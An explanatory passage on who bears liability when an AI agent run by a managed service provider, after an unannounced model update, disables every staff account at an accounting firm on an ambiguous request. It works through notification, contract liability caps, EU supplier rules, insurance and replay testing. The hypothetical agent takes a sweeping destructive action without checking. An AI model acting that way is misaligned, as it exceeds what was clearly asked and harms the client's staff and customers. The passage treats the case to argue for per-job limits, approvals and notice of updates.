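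Even if the law doesn't require it, the MSP should tell the client immediately. Email won't work, because the staff can't sign in to read it. A text message asking 50 people to reset their passwords would look like fraud, a problem Business Quarter raises about incident notices in general. The MSP and the client should agree on a phone contact in advance and keep the number somewhere outside the client's systems.

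| Party | Duties | Who might claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Probably none under NIS2, as an accounting firm, but it owes its own customers their work on time | Its customers |
| MSP | The rules on changes, access, logs and reports, and its contract with the client | The client |
| Platform vendor | Its contract with the MSP, and possibly the same EU regulation as a cloud provider | The MSP |
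| Model maker | Its contract with the vendor | The vendor |

### How the loss moves along the contracts

The accounting firm has a contract with the MSP and probably none with the vendor or the model maker, so it would normally claim from the MSP. The MSP would have a weak defence if it argued that the request was unclear because it relied on a colour. A technician who received a list of every employee at the firm would have phoned to ask, and a limit of five accounts per job would have stopped the agent.

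Suppose 50 of the firm's staff each lose two hours of work at €60 an hour, which costs the firm €6,000. The firm also owes its customers €40,000 for late tax filings, so its total loss is €46,000. If its contract limits the MSP's liability to a year's fees, here €60,000, the MSP may have to pay the full €46,000.

Suppose the new model caused the same loss at 11 clients. The MSP owes €506,000. If the vendor's liability is also limited to a year's fees, and the MSP pays €1 per user per month for the agent, the MSP can recover at most €120,000 and must cover the other €386,000 itself. It may recover nothing if the vendor's terms exclude lost business and payments to third parties. Each limit is based on the price of one contract, but the damage from a shared mistake grows with the number of clients.

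The same limits affect what the authorities learn. Compensation to customers counts towards the MSP's loss, so €506,000 passes the €500,000 reporting threshold. If the MSP had limited its liability to €20,000 per client, it would owe €220,000 and stay below it, although its clients would have lost just as much.

The parties may also disagree about what kind of event the lockout was. *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that an agent can destroy or disclose information without any attacker, and that it is then unclear whether this is a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limitation of the technology. A vendor that promises compensation for security incidents could call the lockout a limitation. If the MSP's insurance covers unauthorised access, the insurer could object that the MSP gave the agent its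 access on purpose. Before switching the agent on, the MSP should describe this exact case to its insurer and get a written answer. It also can't assume that a vendor's advertising means the loss is covered, as the terms of Atera's guarantee showed.

EU rules give the MSP some grounds to ask for better terms. Where appropriate, its contracts must require suppliers to report security incidents without undue delay and to allow audits or provide audit reports, and must set security requirements for subcontractors, which would include the model maker. An MSP with 80 employees may still find that a large vendor won't negotiate. It can then limit how much it could owe by restricting what the agent may do.

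### Who answers for an update?

Tricia Carroll of monday.com, which sells workplace software, argues in ITPro's *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet* that MSPs should govern the AI agents their customers deploy. She sees an "accountability gap" because it is much less obvious whom to approach about an agent's mistake than about a person's. An MSP knows the client's workflows and sensitive data, so it can monitor the agent, review its output and keep an audit trail. She presents this as a new source of revenue for MSPs. Software vendors would also benefit if someone else took responsibility for their agents.

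The case for holding the MSP responsible is even stronger when it supplies the agent, as in the hypothetical lockout. The MSP chose the product, gave it permission to disable accounts and decided that nobody had to approve each change, all judgements that the client pays it to make.

techUK (2026), a trade association for British technology companies, describes the same shift with less enthusiasm: "Accountability is transferring to firms that were never structured to hold it." It is writing about technology suppliers in general, and its members would benefit from a lighter burden. But an MSP could make the point with some force. It tested an agent that asked questions about unclear lists, and two days before the lockout the vendor replaced that agent with one that didn't. Checking the old agent more carefully would not have revealed how the new one behaved.

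The vendor can reasonably reply that a limit of five accounts per job would have worked with either model, and that the MSP could have set one if the product offered it. The vendor also can't know which lists at which clients are complete. The model maker is even less directly involved, since it sells a general model and may not know that the vendor has connected it to a system that disables accounts.

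EU law partly supports the vendor here. An MSP must analyse the risks from changes to its suppliers' products and take timely measures where appropriate, so it isn't fully excused because the vendor made the change. But the MSP can only analyse a change it knows about, and the European Commission's list of terms that supplier contracts should contain doesn't include advance notice of updates. An MSP has to ask for that notice itself, along with the right to delay an update. Vendors can reasonably refuse long delays for security fixes, but a new model can usually wait two weeks.

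The fairest division of liability is probably for the MSP to compensate the client in every case, and for the vendor to reimburse the MSP when an update caused the mistake and the MSP had no notice of it or could not refuse it. The client then deals with one company and needn't prove which part of the software failed. The MSP still has a reason to set limits, because it bears the loss if it ignored a control that would have prevented the damage. The vendor has a reason to test updates before sending them to every MSP at once.

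This only works if someone can establish whether the update caused the error. The vendor could run the office manager's email 50 times through the old version and 50 times through the new one, in a copy of the system with no real accounts. If the old version never disabled everyone's account and the new one did so in 20 runs, the update very likely caused the error. If both did so about equally often, the MSP had been lucky until then. The test requires the vendor to keep the old version, and the model maker to keep the old model available, for at least as long as a client can bring a claim. An MSP should get both commitments in writing before it lets the agent disable any accounts.
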